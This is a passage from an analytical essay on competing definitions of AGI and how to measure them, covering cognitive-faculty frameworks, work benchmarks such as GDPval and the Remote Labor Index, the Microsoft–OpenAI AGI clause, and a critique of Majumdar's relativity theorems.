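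The percentiles also need margins of error, partly because the same model can give very different results when it repeats a task. In November 2026 Google DeepMind launched a benchmark for this problem, Humanity's First Exam, which has 544 prompts (Kelly, 2026, *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*). It checks whether models get simple everyday questions right every time (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). An average score can hide this kind of inconsistency. A model that gets each of ten questions right 90% of the time has the same average as one that always gets the same nine right and the tenth wrong, but only the second model can be relied on for any of the questions.

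Burnell and colleagues' three profiles describe hypothetical systems. Good tests are scarce for half of the faculties, so Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions, held a contest in March and April 2026 to get more. Entrants designed tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions or social cognition. Burnell and colleagues announced $200,000 in prizes and said they would publish the results on June 1.

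An entry described in *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) tests planning by having models assign employees to shifts. A program computes the best possible schedule, and the model's schedule is scored against it from 0 to 100. The average score across models fell from 81.5 on small schedules to 28.6 on large ones. Even within this narrow ability, which of two models did better depended on the size of the problem. GPT-5.4 beat Claude Opus 4.6 by 85.4 to 53.6 on medium schedules but lost by 31.2 to 47.6 on large ones. Because the scores compare models with the best possible schedule rather than with people, the test would need a human sample before it could yield a percentile.

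*Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* reports that another entry, a test of executive functions, won a prize. A set of prize-winning tests is not enough for a profile, which also requires the human sample and the independent checks.

### Where the two lists differ

Using the human mind as a model narrows the choice of tasks but doesn't settle it, and the two teams produced different lists. Hendrycks and colleagues treat mathematics, reading and writing, and speed as whole domains, while Burnell and colleagues treat metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition as whole faculties. The first list covers some social ability, including two points for theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know and want. But a system with no social understanding would lose only a few of the 100 points, while on DeepMind's framework it would clearly lack human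 generality.

*A Definition of AGI*, for example, gives speed as much weight as reasoning, with one point each for things like reaction time and drawing circles with a mouse. Burnell and colleagues leave speed off their list because it depends partly on hardware and networks, though they want testers to measure it throughout. A model could therefore gain points under *A Definition of AGI* by running on faster computers.

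Hendrycks and colleagues exclude movement and touch because they want to measure a mind, not the quality of its motors and sensors. Burnell and colleagues count control of a body or robot as part of generation, but leave touch and smell for later versions. Under Hendrycks and colleagues' scoring, a system that could neither see nor hear would lose all 20 points for visual and auditory processing and 8 of the 10 for working memory, however well it reasoned. Nobody would conclude that a person who is deaf and blind lacks general intelligence. Burnell and colleagues concede that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently, but they don't say how many it can do without.

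Neither list includes propensities, meaning what a system tends to do rather than what it can do. Burnell and colleagues want separate tests for them because some, such as a willingness to take risks, affect how safe a system is. The other scheme does seem to measure one propensity, the tendency to guess. It gives four points for not inventing facts, and GPT-5 got none of them. Khoja and Hiscott report that GPT-5 gave false answers to more than 30% of the questions on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, where the limit for earning the points is 5%. A model that lacks a fact could still say that it doesn't know, so its score on this item depends partly on how often it guesses instead.

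Hendrycks and colleagues add up their domain scores because they want a number that can replace vague argument about how close AGI is. They admit that the number can mislead, since a system with full marks in nine domains and none for long-term storage would score 90 and still have a kind of amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing the score for each domain as well. They also compare intelligence to an engine that is only as good as its weakest parts. Adding up scores conflicts with this comparison because it lets strong domains make up for weak ones, which is the main objection in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*.

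Burnell and colleagues give no total score, though they never argue against one. Under their rule, one weak faculty is enough to fail a system, and a total would hide that weakness. Their approach still requires some weighting, because someone has to combine results from many different tasks into a single percentile for memory, and they leave open how to do it.

### Whether human abilities are the right parts for a machine

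CHC theory describes how people differ. Factor analysis groups two tests together when people who do well on one do well on the other, which may be because of how people grow up. A child with a good memory, for example, will pick up more words and more facts. Machines acquire their abilities differently, so a machine may have one of these abilities without the other.

GPT-5 scores 9 out of 10 for general knowledge and 0 for storing new memories. People can only get knowledge by storing it, so a knowledge test is also indirect evidence that a person can learn. Adults who develop amnesia are an exception because they may keep what they knew before, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues use the word "amnesia" for AI models. A model gets its knowledge from training that has already ended, so the same test is no evidence that it can go on learning.

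A test may also measure one ability in people and another in machines. According to Khoja and Hiscott, the best models score 15 to 40 points higher on Raven's matrices when testers describe the puzzles in words than when they show the pictures. With the descriptions, these models do better than most people. An engineer also enlarged some ARC-AGI puzzles without changing their logic, and the models did much worse, though a person would hardly notice the difference. Khoja and Hiscott think the models probably struggle with seeing rather than reasoning. A psychologist can usually assume that a person taking the test sees the puzzle properly. To account for this problem in models, Hendrycks and colleagues give half the points for the verbal version of the matrices and half for the visual version.

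They also respond to the general objection. In people, reasoning about new problems strongly predicts results on other mental tests, which would be a reason to give it extra weight. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that this may not hold for AI, and they weight all ten domains equally because they don't know which matter most in a machine. But this makes CHC theory much less attractive, because the evidence for it consists of correlations between people's scores. If machines need not show the same correlations, these are weak grounds for dividing up a machine's abilities in the same way.

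The remaining argument rests on the definition. If AGI means matching a well-educated adult, testers should check for the abilities such an adult has, whether or not a single underlying ability produces them in the machine. A driving examiner tests both parking and emergency stops without assuming that one skill underlies both.

Even as a checklist, though, the scheme departs from the human abilities it is modelled on. It gives three points for generating pictures and short videos, such as a grizzly bear catching a fish. People can imagine that scene, but they can't produce a video of it without tools. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge the difference but keep the item because they consider turning ideas into images a critical part of general intelligence today, so a well-educated adult working unaided could not score 100.

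Burnell and colleagues try to avoid the objection by defining each faculty by what a system achieves, not how it works. They ask only how well a system keeps track of information over time, and don't divide memory into short-term and long-term because that division reflects the human brain. Hendrycks and colleagues do divide it. When a model relies on a huge context window because it has no lasting memory, they call this a "capability contortion", a workaround that makes a system look more general than it is. They argue that this workaround uses too much computation and fails on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context.

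That argument is about present technology. If a future system could reread a year of conversations accurately and with little compute at the start of every session, it would have a good memory by DeepMind's standard. Someone who still called this a contortion could no longer object that it was inefficient or unreliable, and would have to argue that an ability counts only if the machine has it in the way people do. Many people would also count the saved conversations as part of the harness, so the judgment depends partly on whether a score is meant to describe the model alone.

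Burnell and colleagues think some aspects of human cognition probably don't matter for machines. They also expect machines to develop abilities that aren't on the list, and note that some machines can already sense distance with lasers. They expect a model that is weak at planning to struggle with long jobs, and one that is weak in social understanding to struggle with complicated dealings with people, but they say researchers still have to show this. Studies of these predictions would be a fair test of the human categories. If a low score in one faculty predicted a model's failures on real tasks better than its average score did, that would be a reason to use the category for machines, apart from its usefulness for describing people.

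## The view that AGI is a level of performance at tasks and jobs

Other researchers judge a machine by the work it does rather than by its mental abilities. They consider a system an AGI once it does enough of the things people do, and does them well enough.

One reason for this view is that people can inspect results. A lawyer can tell whether a contract is sound without knowing how the machine that drafted it works. Nobody has a comparable test for whether the machine understands the contract, and scientists have no agreed method for detecting consciousness in machines. *Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) therefore argues that a definition should rest on capabilities, not on the processes behind them. It adds that language models perform well without learning the way people do, so a definition shouldn't require resemblance to the brain. Capabilities also matter more to society, since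 a machine that can do an accountant's work threatens accountants' jobs whether or not it has a mind.

Chollet's objection applies here too. A system can excel at known tasks because its developers prepared it for them. Morris and colleagues address this partly by requiring an AGI to be able to learn new skills. They also require it to know when to ask a person for help.

### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues, who include Legg, rate systems on two axes. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level of performance. Level 0, which sits below the five levels in the table, is for software without AI, such as a calculator.

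| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems | General systems in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
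| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

The percentiles refer to adults who have the skill, so a system's English writing is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. A general system's overall level is the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged the leading chatbots to be Level 1 overall because they were "Competent" at short essays and simple programming but only "Emerging" at most other things, including mathematics and getting facts right.

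*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) reports that the systems of about 2024 still reached only "Emerging" on this scale. Both placements are out of date. Mathematics was one of the weak subjects in 2023, but in September 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems.

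Morris and colleagues deliberately proposed no benchmark, so new scores alone would not be enough to re-rate today's models. They leave open which tasks count, whether some are compulsory and what share a system must pass. Their definition says "most" tasks, but when they discuss testing they expect the share to be "a very high percentage", though probably not 100%. A system that passes 60% of the tasks would meet the definition but not the standard they expect for testing. Aguilera Briones adds that no fixed procedure governs changes to the levels or the choice of benchmarks.

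Researchers can also choose the wrong comparison group. Morris and colleagues rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as "Expert" because it makes better pictures than most people could draw, but by their own rule they should have compared it with people who can draw.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that this scale has only two degrees of generality, narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that they propose five instead, based on the number and variety of tasks a system masters.

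### OpenAI's definition, term by term

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues think this roughly matches their "Virtuoso" level. They place their co-author Legg's older definition, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, two levels lower, at "Competent". A machine could therefore meet Legg's definition but fall well short of OpenAI's.

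OpenAI's definition requires AGI to be **highly autonomous**. To show this, a system would have to work for long periods without a person telling it what to do next or correcting its mistakes. A system that did brilliant work but needed constant supervision would not qualify. Morris and colleagues leave autonomy out of their definition of AGI and grade it on a separate scale, which runs from AI as a tool, through consultant, collaborator and expert, to a fully independent agent. They separate the two because people may build an AGI and still choose to use it only as a tool.

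To test whether a system can "outperform humans", a tester needs to know which humans to compare it with, and whether to compare quality, speed or cost. A system might write worse reports than a consultant but cost a thousandth as much. "Outperform" also seems to require doing better than humans, but in the main tests of real work, a system also gets credit for doing equally well.

**"Most"** could refer to occupations, tasks, working hours or earnings. Each measure needs different data, and a system could pass on one and fail on another.

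Taken literally, "economically valuable work" in OpenAI's definition includes plumbing and nursing, so the evidence for AGI would have to include robots. Morris and colleagues suspect that OpenAI did not mean this, since it closed its robotics division in 2021. They also doubt that economic value captures everything people mean by intelligence, because emotional intelligence and artistic creativity may have no clear price. Some hard work, such as looking after one's own children, is also unpaid.

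OpenAI's wording has varied. Its *Our vision for the future of AGI* defines AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which mentions neither work nor autonomy. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), OpenAI's new 2026 statement of principles gives AGI less prominence than the charter did.

### Tests on real work

OpenAI built its own test of economically valuable work, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It covers 44 mostly digital occupations with high total pay, chosen from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output. Workers in these occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the 1,320 tasks based on their own work. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a quote for a client. The average task takes an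 expert about seven hours.

For a public subset of 220 tasks, other experts in the same occupation compare the model's work with a professional's, without being told which is which. Each comparison takes more than an hour, and two experts agree 71% of the time. The graders could sometimes guess the source because responses from the model Grok occasionally included its name.

In 2025 the best model on GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with experts. By April 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, GPT-5.5 scored 84.9%, Claude Opus 4.7 80.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 67.3%. A second professional of equal skill would presumably win or tie a little over half the time, so GPT-5.5 outperformed the experts on these tasks. OpenAI gave no GDPval score when it announced GPT-6 Astra.

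*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses projects that freelancers had already completed, instead of tasks written by experts. Its 240 projects include animated advertisements, floor plans and product designs. On average, they took people 29 hours and cost $633. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files. Three evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

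At first the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5%. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. Part of the increase may come from a better harness, which gave the newer agents up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent that criticised their work until it approved the work or the budget ran out.

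The center also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge, which passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for the humans. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its 3D model was crude. To catch this, an evaluator has to open the 3D file in the right program and inspect it, which AI judges still do poorly.

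GPT-5.5 thus matched or beat professionals on 85% of one set of paid tasks and 6% of another. The gap probably has more to do with the type of work than with its length. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, while the index leans towards multimedia because evaluators had to be able to judge the results by looking or listening. The index's projects also take longer, but length doesn't explain the gap, because models did no worse on its long projects than on its short ones. The two tests therefore support opposite answers to the question of whether GPT-5.5 "outperforms humans at economically valuable work".

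The index also shows that a system's result can depend on whether "most" is measured by the number of projects or by their value. In the first round, Manus completed 2.5% of the projects, but these were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2% of the total value. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each completed 2.1% of the projects, but Sonnet's were worth about one and a half times as much as Grok's.

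A newer benchmark covers professional workflows in 55 sub-industries, with results that testers can verify. On the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, the best system, Gemini 4 Carbon, passes 45.9% of the 122 public tasks, and GPT-6 Astra passes 42.6%. By this measure, the strongest systems pass nearly half of the tasks but not yet "most" of them.

### From winning a task to replacing a worker

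A model that wins 85% of comparisons can't necessarily replace 85% of workers, or even one worker, partly because the tests leave out much of each job. For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues counted an occupation as digital if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, weighted by importance and frequency. The remaining tasks can include physical work, which GDPval does not test. It also excludes tasks that require conversation with other people, long familiarity with a workplace, or use of a company's own software. Mazeika and colleagues excluded tutoring, project management, and any other work that requires dealing with clients or working in a team.

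In both tests, someone has also already decided what needs doing and gathered the material. Patwardhan and colleagues measured how much this helps by cutting their prompts to 42% of their original length, removing details such as where to find the data. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context, which is a large part of the work in many jobs.

Someone must check the work as well. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the time for a task when an expert tries the model once, reviews the result and redoes the task if it isn't good enough:

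expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

Here M is the model's working time, R is the expert's review time, w is the share of tasks on which the model's work beats the human's, and H is the time the expert would take alone. On average, H was 404 minutes and R was 109. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and beat the human's work on 39% of tasks, so the expected time was 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. The model alone was 90 times as fast as the expert alone, but an expert using the model was only 1.12 times as fast. With the older GPT-4o, which won on 12.5% of tasks, experts would have taken longer than working alone.

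Review time limits how much better models can speed up an expert's work. In February 2026, Brand and Burnham reported 60% wins and 14% ties for GPT-5.2 Pro. If the other times stayed the same, a 60% win rate would make the expert about 1.5 times as fast. Even a model that always won would make the expert only about 3.6 times as fast, because each review would still take 109 minutes. The estimate is somewhat pessimistic, since experts would get quicker at reviewing with practice. But to gain much more than that, an employer would have to stop checking most of the work.

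Whether that is safe depends more on the worst errors than on the win rate. Other experts examined a sample of GPT-5's losing entries and most often found them acceptable but weaker than the human's. They rated about 3% catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud. The formula leaves out the cost of such mistakes, and one of them could cancel the savings from hundreds of good reports.

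Brand and Burnham conclude that very high scores on these tests would change jobs without eliminating them. Workers would spend less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers already do. Because OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "autonomous", a system that still depended on people for this work would not meet the definition, even if it scored 100% on GDPval.

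### When money depends on the definition

For years, OpenAI's contract with its main investor, Microsoft, licensed only technology that fell short of AGI. OpenAI's board was to decide when the company had reached AGI, so OpenAI could end some of Microsoft's rights by applying a definition whose every term is open to dispute.

In December 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a financial threshold for AGI in 2023. OpenAI would reach it once it had systems capable of generating about $100 billion in profits for its early investors. Profits are easier to check than whether a system outperforms humans at "most economically valuable work", but they are a poor guide to generality because a very popular narrow product could earn that much. An AGI might also never reach the threshold if a rival sold an equally good system cheaply.

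In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI. This took the decision away from OpenAI's board, though the panel would still have needed a definition of AGI. The companies also reduced the verdict's effect on Microsoft's rights. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel confirmed AGI or in 2030, whichever came first, but its rights to models and products would last until 2032 regardless of the verdict.

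The panel never became important. On February 27, 2026, the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for confirming it were unchanged, but on April 27 they announced new terms that replaced the definition, on which billions of dollars could depend, with fixed dates and a cap on payments. Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032, but no longer exclusively, and has stopped paying OpenAI a share of revenue (Microsoft, 2026). OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share until 2030, up to a fixed total and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The software developer Simon Willison (2026) and the analysis firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) both took that phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied.

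A financial test for AGI can leave conditions unstated. On Lex Fridman's podcast in March 2026, Fridman proposed that an AI would count as AGI if it could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than $1 billion. He asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, how many years away that was, and Huang answered that it had already happened. His answer depended on Fridman not having said that the company must last. Huang imagined an AI agent creating a simple app that huge numbers of people used briefly before it went out of business. He said the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia was zero.

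Huang was answering a stated test, unlike in the claims that he and OpenAI's Greg Brockman made in September 2026. But the test was weak because it set no minimum lifetime for the company and no limit on the number of attempts, so one lucky success among thousands of failures would pass. A similar proposal by Mustafa Suleyman, which Morris and colleagues discuss, would require an AI to turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. It fixes the starting money and roughly the time, but an AI could still pass by luck. Morris and colleagues also worry that an AI aiming only for profit might pursue it in harmful ways.

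### Prices, laws and adoption

Economic definitions can also measure things other than a machine's ability. If the law requires a human doctor to sign every prescription, even a perfect diagnostic system can't replace doctors. New technology also spreads slowly, and Patwardhan and colleagues note that electricity, airplanes and computers took years or decades to reach the whole economy. If AGI means that machines actually do most of the work, the same system could be an AGI in one country and not in another with stricter laws.

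Morris and colleagues reply that AGI should be defined by whether a system could do the work if people let it, not by whether it has been deployed. AGI would then be more like solubility, which a substance has even if it is never put in water. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both follow this approach by testing work outside the market. The reply doesn't work for the $100 billion threshold, because even the potential to make a profit depends on competitors and customers.

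A claim about a system's potential has to specify the conditions in which it is used. Morris and colleagues think that DALL-E 2 was an "Expert" system in theory but often only "Competent" in practice, because most people couldn't write prompts that got the best results from it. They want tests to approximate how a system performs in actual use, so a tester has to decide how much skill to assume users have.

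Prices remain a problem even when testers ignore adoption, because they determine how much each kind of work counts. If machines take over bookkeeping and its price collapses, bookkeeping becomes a smaller share of economically valuable work, and the work that people still do becomes a larger share. Machines could therefore take over one occupation after another without ever doing "most" economically valuable work. Testers can avoid this by fixing the list of work and its prices at a certain date, as Mazeika and colleagues do when they track how far AI lowers the cost of completing their 240 projects.

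But a fixed list describes the work of the past. Electronic calculators took over the jobs of people who did sums for a living, who then learned other jobs that calculators couldn't do. Mazeika and colleagues argue that AI may be different. A system that could do all of today's remote work would probably have the general skills to learn new jobs as they appeared, provided its developers hadn't fitted it to the existing ones. To check this, testers would have to give the system work that neither it nor its developers had seen, which is what Chollet asks for.

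## The view that AGI exists only relative to chosen tasks and conditions

GPT-5.5's results on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index support opposite conclusions about its general ability. Anyone who thinks of general ability as a property of the system will ask which result is closer to the truth. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that "this system is an AGI" is neither true nor false until the speaker specifies which tasks count, how often each one comes up, how to score performance and what resources the system may use. This is the most exact version of the frame-dependent view, but several of its theorems prove less than Majumdar says.

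### The no-free-lunch theorems

Suppose a lamp is either on or off each evening, and a program predicts its state on the fourth evening from its state on the first three. Four evenings allow 16 patterns. Each record of the first three evenings fits exactly two patterns, one ending with the lamp on and one with it off. So a program that always predicts the same state as the night before is right in 8 of the 16 patterns. Programs that always predict the opposite state, or always predict "on", are also right in 8.

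Under the general theorem, no learning method predicts unseen cases better than any other when results are averaged over all possible problems, each with equal weight. *Computational reach of machine learning models is independent of untrained quantum resources* (2023) credits the first explicit version to David Wolpert, who was comparing learning algorithms. Wolpert and William Macready then popularised the name "no free lunch" with a version for optimisation, the search for the best of many options. The restriction to unseen cases matters because a program could otherwise gain by memorising old ones. Wolpert's *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) compares this restriction to one in the optimisation version, which covers only methods that never check the same option twice.

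Majumdar concludes that "general learning" can't mean the ability to learn anything. A method that does well on some problems does correspondingly worse on others, so anyone who calls a learner general is assuming some distribution of problems.

That much follows, but the theorem depends heavily on the equal weights. In the lamp example, equal weights mean assuming that the lamp's past is no guide to its future. Real lamps follow their owners' habits, and a learner that looks for habits will beat one that doesn't. *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* identifies the conditions under which the result still holds with unequal weights and finds that they "can not be expected to be fulfilled". *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) argues for an exception when the weighting favours simple problems, as Legg and Hutter's measure does. A learner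 needs assumptions about which problems are likely, but the theorems don't show that all assumptions are equally good.

### Goertzel's weights for environments and goals

Legg and Hutter's own weights depend on what Goertzel calls "some assumed universal programming language". Goertzel left the weights open instead. His *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010) proposes a measure called pragmatic general intelligence, meant for people and practical AI systems, which are partly universal and partly specialised. In the version in *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), slightly simplified, an agent π scores

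Σ ν(e) × γ(g, e) × V(π, e, g), summed over environments e and goals g

where

- ν(e) is the weight of the environment
- γ(g, e) is the weight of the goal in that environment
- V(π, e, g) is how far the agent can expect to achieve the goal, over a period that suits it.

In an office where the only goals are writing reports and negotiating with suppliers, an agent might achieve 0.9 at writing and 0.1 at negotiating. Its overall score is 0.74 if writing has 80% of the weight, and 0.26 if negotiating does.

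A second measure, efficient pragmatic general intelligence, divides achievement by the computing resources used, so it can favour crude agents. An agent that achieves 0.1 with one unit of computing scores 0.1, while an agent that achieves 0.9 with ten units scores only 0.09. Legg and Hutter reject any such adjustment for resources.

Goertzel also defines breadth separately from ability, as the entropy of an agent's competence across contexts. Entropy is high when competence is spread evenly and zero when it is all in one context. An agent that performs equally well in four equally weighted contexts has a breadth of 2 bits, even if it performs badly in all of them compared with other agents. If one context gets 97% of the weight and the others 1% each, the same agent's breadth falls to about 0.24 bits. So under this definition, even measuring how general an agent is requires weights for the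 contexts.

### Majumdar's definition

Majumdar replaces the score with a yes-or-no statement, AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B). It says that agent A is an AGI relative to four things:

- T, the family of tasks
- μ, the distribution, which gives each task its probability
- Π, the performance measure
- B, the budget of computation, memory, practice, time and tool use.

To qualify, the agent must satisfy nine axioms, most of which have a pass mark or a permitted failure rate.

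| Axiom | What the agent must do |
|---|---|
| Breadth | Reach a set score on all but a small share of tasks |
| Adaptivity | Reach a set score on a new task after limited practice |
| Transfer | Do better on new tasks after experience of others from the same distribution |
| Compositionality | Usually manage two tasks combined if it can manage each alone, without an explosion in resources |
| Robustness | Lose little when someone rewords or slightly alters a task |
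| Autonomy | Succeed when given a goal, without task-specific reprogramming |
| Tool use | Do better with tools than without |
| Calibration | Succeed about as often as its stated confidence implies |
| Constraint adherence | Succeed without breaking safety or other rules, with rare exceptions |

The conditions for transfer and tool use require a fixed gain, so a very strong agent can fail them because it has too little room to improve. If the required gain is 0.05, an agent that already averages 0.97 without tools can't improve by more than 0.03. It would therefore not count as an AGI, while a weaker agent that relied on its tools could.

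Majumdar's definition includes four of the five parts of an evaluation frame and leaves out the human comparison group. Majumdar calls "human level" a sociological comparison, and it has no fixed meaning because people differ in schooling, culture and access to tools. But without a human comparison, the definition doesn't specify how high the pass marks should be. If they are low enough, a weak system that few people would call an AGI could satisfy all nine axioms.

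### What the relativity theorem leaves open

According to the relativity theorem, the same agent can be an AGI under one distribution and not under another. Majumdar proves it by taking a task that the agent does well and a task that it does badly. One distribution puts all its weight on the good task and the other puts all its weight on the bad one, and the pass marks lie between the two results. An agent that can translate French but can't read a map would thus pass when every task is French translation and fail when every task is map-reading. (Doing one task well doesn't guarantee transfer or calibration, so the proof is incomplete for some of the axioms, but a fuller example is probably easy to build.)

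Nobody would test for generality with either of those distributions. The proof shows that a claim of AGI needs a stated set of tasks, weights and conditions. It does not show whether one such set is better than the rest, or whether all the sensible ones would give the same result.

Majumdar also put the distribution into the definition of AGI before proving that whether a system qualifies depends on the distribution. A physicist could prove just as easily that an object's weight depends on the planet it is on, but the object still has a mass, which explains its weight on every planet. Someone who holds the intrinsic view can accept the relativity theorem and still look for a property of AI models that explains their scores under every distribution.

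Majumdar also argues that because an agent's average score varies with the distribution, the agent must meet any fixed standard under some distributions and miss it under others. This does not follow. If an agent scores 0.95 on some tasks and 0.97 on the rest, its average changes with the weights but always exceeds a pass mark of 0.9.

Majumdar's theorem on "distribution-independent AGI" supports this objection. The theorem is that an agent's lowest average score, over all possible distributions of a finite set of tasks, equals its score on its worst task, because a tester could put all the weight on that task. AGI can therefore be independent of the distribution, but the agent must pass every task in the set. Majumdar instead takes the theorem to rule out such AGI. Passing every task is a very demanding condition, but it makes sense. Burnell and colleagues impose a similar one when they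 let one weak faculty disqualify a system, so they need no weights between faculties.

### How much a change of tasks matters

The fragility theorem is about small changes in the distribution. Majumdar measures these by total variation, the largest difference between the weights that two distributions give to any one set of tasks. If phone calls make up 30% of an office's work one year and 35% the next, and the other tasks keep their relative proportions, the total variation is 0.05.

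Majumdar says that if an agent fails even one task, "arbitrarily small" shifts can break the breadth axiom. The proof moves weight onto the failed task, but it needs to move more than the permitted failure rate. If the axiom permits failure on 10% of tasks and the agent fails on 2%, no shift below 0.08 can break the axiom, because a shift can't raise the failure rate by more than its own size. An arbitrarily small shift can break the axiom if the agent fails on exactly 10% of tasks, but that kind of sensitivity is true of anything exactly on a threshold.

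A better case for fragility uses the calibration axiom, which Majumdar doesn't use in this argument. The axiom applies to every level of confidence, however rarely the agent reports it. Suppose an agent reports 97% confidence on only one task, which it fails and which currently has no weight. Giving that task any weight, even a billionth, makes the agent violate the axiom. An evaluator could fix this by ignoring confidence levels that almost never occur.

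The theorem on robustness contains a mistake. According to the theorem, the robustness axiom fails whenever an alteration harms performance on any share of tasks greater than zero. But the axiom permits some failures. If rewording the tasks harms performance on 3% of them and the axiom permits 5%, the agent still satisfies the axiom. Majumdar's proof works only when the permitted share is zero.

Majumdar also misreads a result about transfer. The result limits the expected difference between an agent's average score on its practice tasks and its average score over the whole distribution. The limit is √(2I/n), where n is the number of practice tasks and I is the amount of information the agent absorbed from them. A small I therefore keeps the expected difference small, yet Majumdar concludes that when I is small, the practice results are poor evidence of wider ability.

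Real systems can still fail when the tasks change. The total variation distance between two sets of tasks with no task in common is 1, the maximum. The distance between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index is close to 1, so the mathematics gives no reason to expect a system's score on one to hold on the other.

### Whether anyone can certify an AGI

Majumdar claims that no computer program can certify AGI. The argument relies on Rice's theorem of 1953. No checker can take any program and always decide correctly whether it behaves in a given way, unless all programs behave that way or none do. This is because a checker can't always distinguish programs that never finish from programs that are merely slow.

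But Majumdar's agents have budgets. An agent that hasn't finished when its time runs out has failed the task, and the checker can detect this by counting the steps. Majumdar's appendix treats a run that exceeds its budget as one that never ends, which brings back a difficulty that the budget had removed. With a finite list of tasks that a computer can simulate, a checker could run the agent on all of them and apply the axioms. This might take longer than the age of the universe, but the question would still be decidable. Even with an infinite list, some finite part must carry 99.9% of the weight. If the weights can be calculated, running the agent on that part gives the success rate to within a tenth of a percentage point.

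Evaluators don't need to run every task anyway, since they can draw a random sample. By Hoeffding's inequality, if they draw n tasks independently, the probability that the observed success rate is off by more than ε is at most

2e^(−2nε²)

For an error of 5 percentage points, this probability drops below 5% at n = 738. This sample size is the same whether the distribution covers a thousand tasks or a trillion. If a system succeeds on 96% of 738 tasks, an evaluator can be at least 95% confident that its true success rate is 91% or more. Reducing the error to one percentage point would require 18,445 tasks.

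Checking robustness takes more work. To estimate the effects of 1,000 alterations, all to within 5 points, an evaluator would have to run every altered version of 2,120 tasks, which is more than two million runs. Sampling also assumes that the system stays the same from task to task and that the evaluator can draw from the stated distribution. Nobody has a complete list of economically valuable work to draw from, and in practice this is a much bigger obstacle than Rice's theorem.

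Majumdar makes a separate argument against finite tests when the evaluator sees a sample but doesn't know the distribution. Majumdar compares a distribution on which the agent always succeeds with another in which a task the agent fails has a probability above the permitted failure rate, and says no test can reliably tell them apart. But if the permitted rate is 10%, the failed task will turn up within 50 draws more than 99% of the time. The argument is sound only for cases very close to the pass mark, such as failure rates of 10% and 10.01%, which are a problem for every measurement with a cut-off.

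These weaknesses also affect Majumdar's claim that schemes for self-improving AI are "ill-posed" if the system has to certify that its successor is an AGI. Rice's theorem rules out only a checker that is right about every possible program. A system could still test its successor on a sample, or use a checker that sometimes answers "don't know". Majumdar also limits the certifier to the agent's own computing budget. This is a real constraint, since an agent with only enough computing power for one long task can't put its successor through 738 of them, but a bigger budget would remove it.

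### LeCun and Hassabis on human generality

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has long disliked the word "general". Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes a talk he gave in Paris in February 2025, in which he said that Meta, then his employer, preferred "Advanced Machine Intelligence" because "human intelligence is actually quite specialized". He went further that December on The Information Bottleneck's podcast *EP20* (2025). The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports him saying that there is no such thing as general intelligence and that people's impression of being general is "simply an illusion". He gave the example of chess, which he said humans are bad at because they lack the memory and speed to search through many possible continuations.

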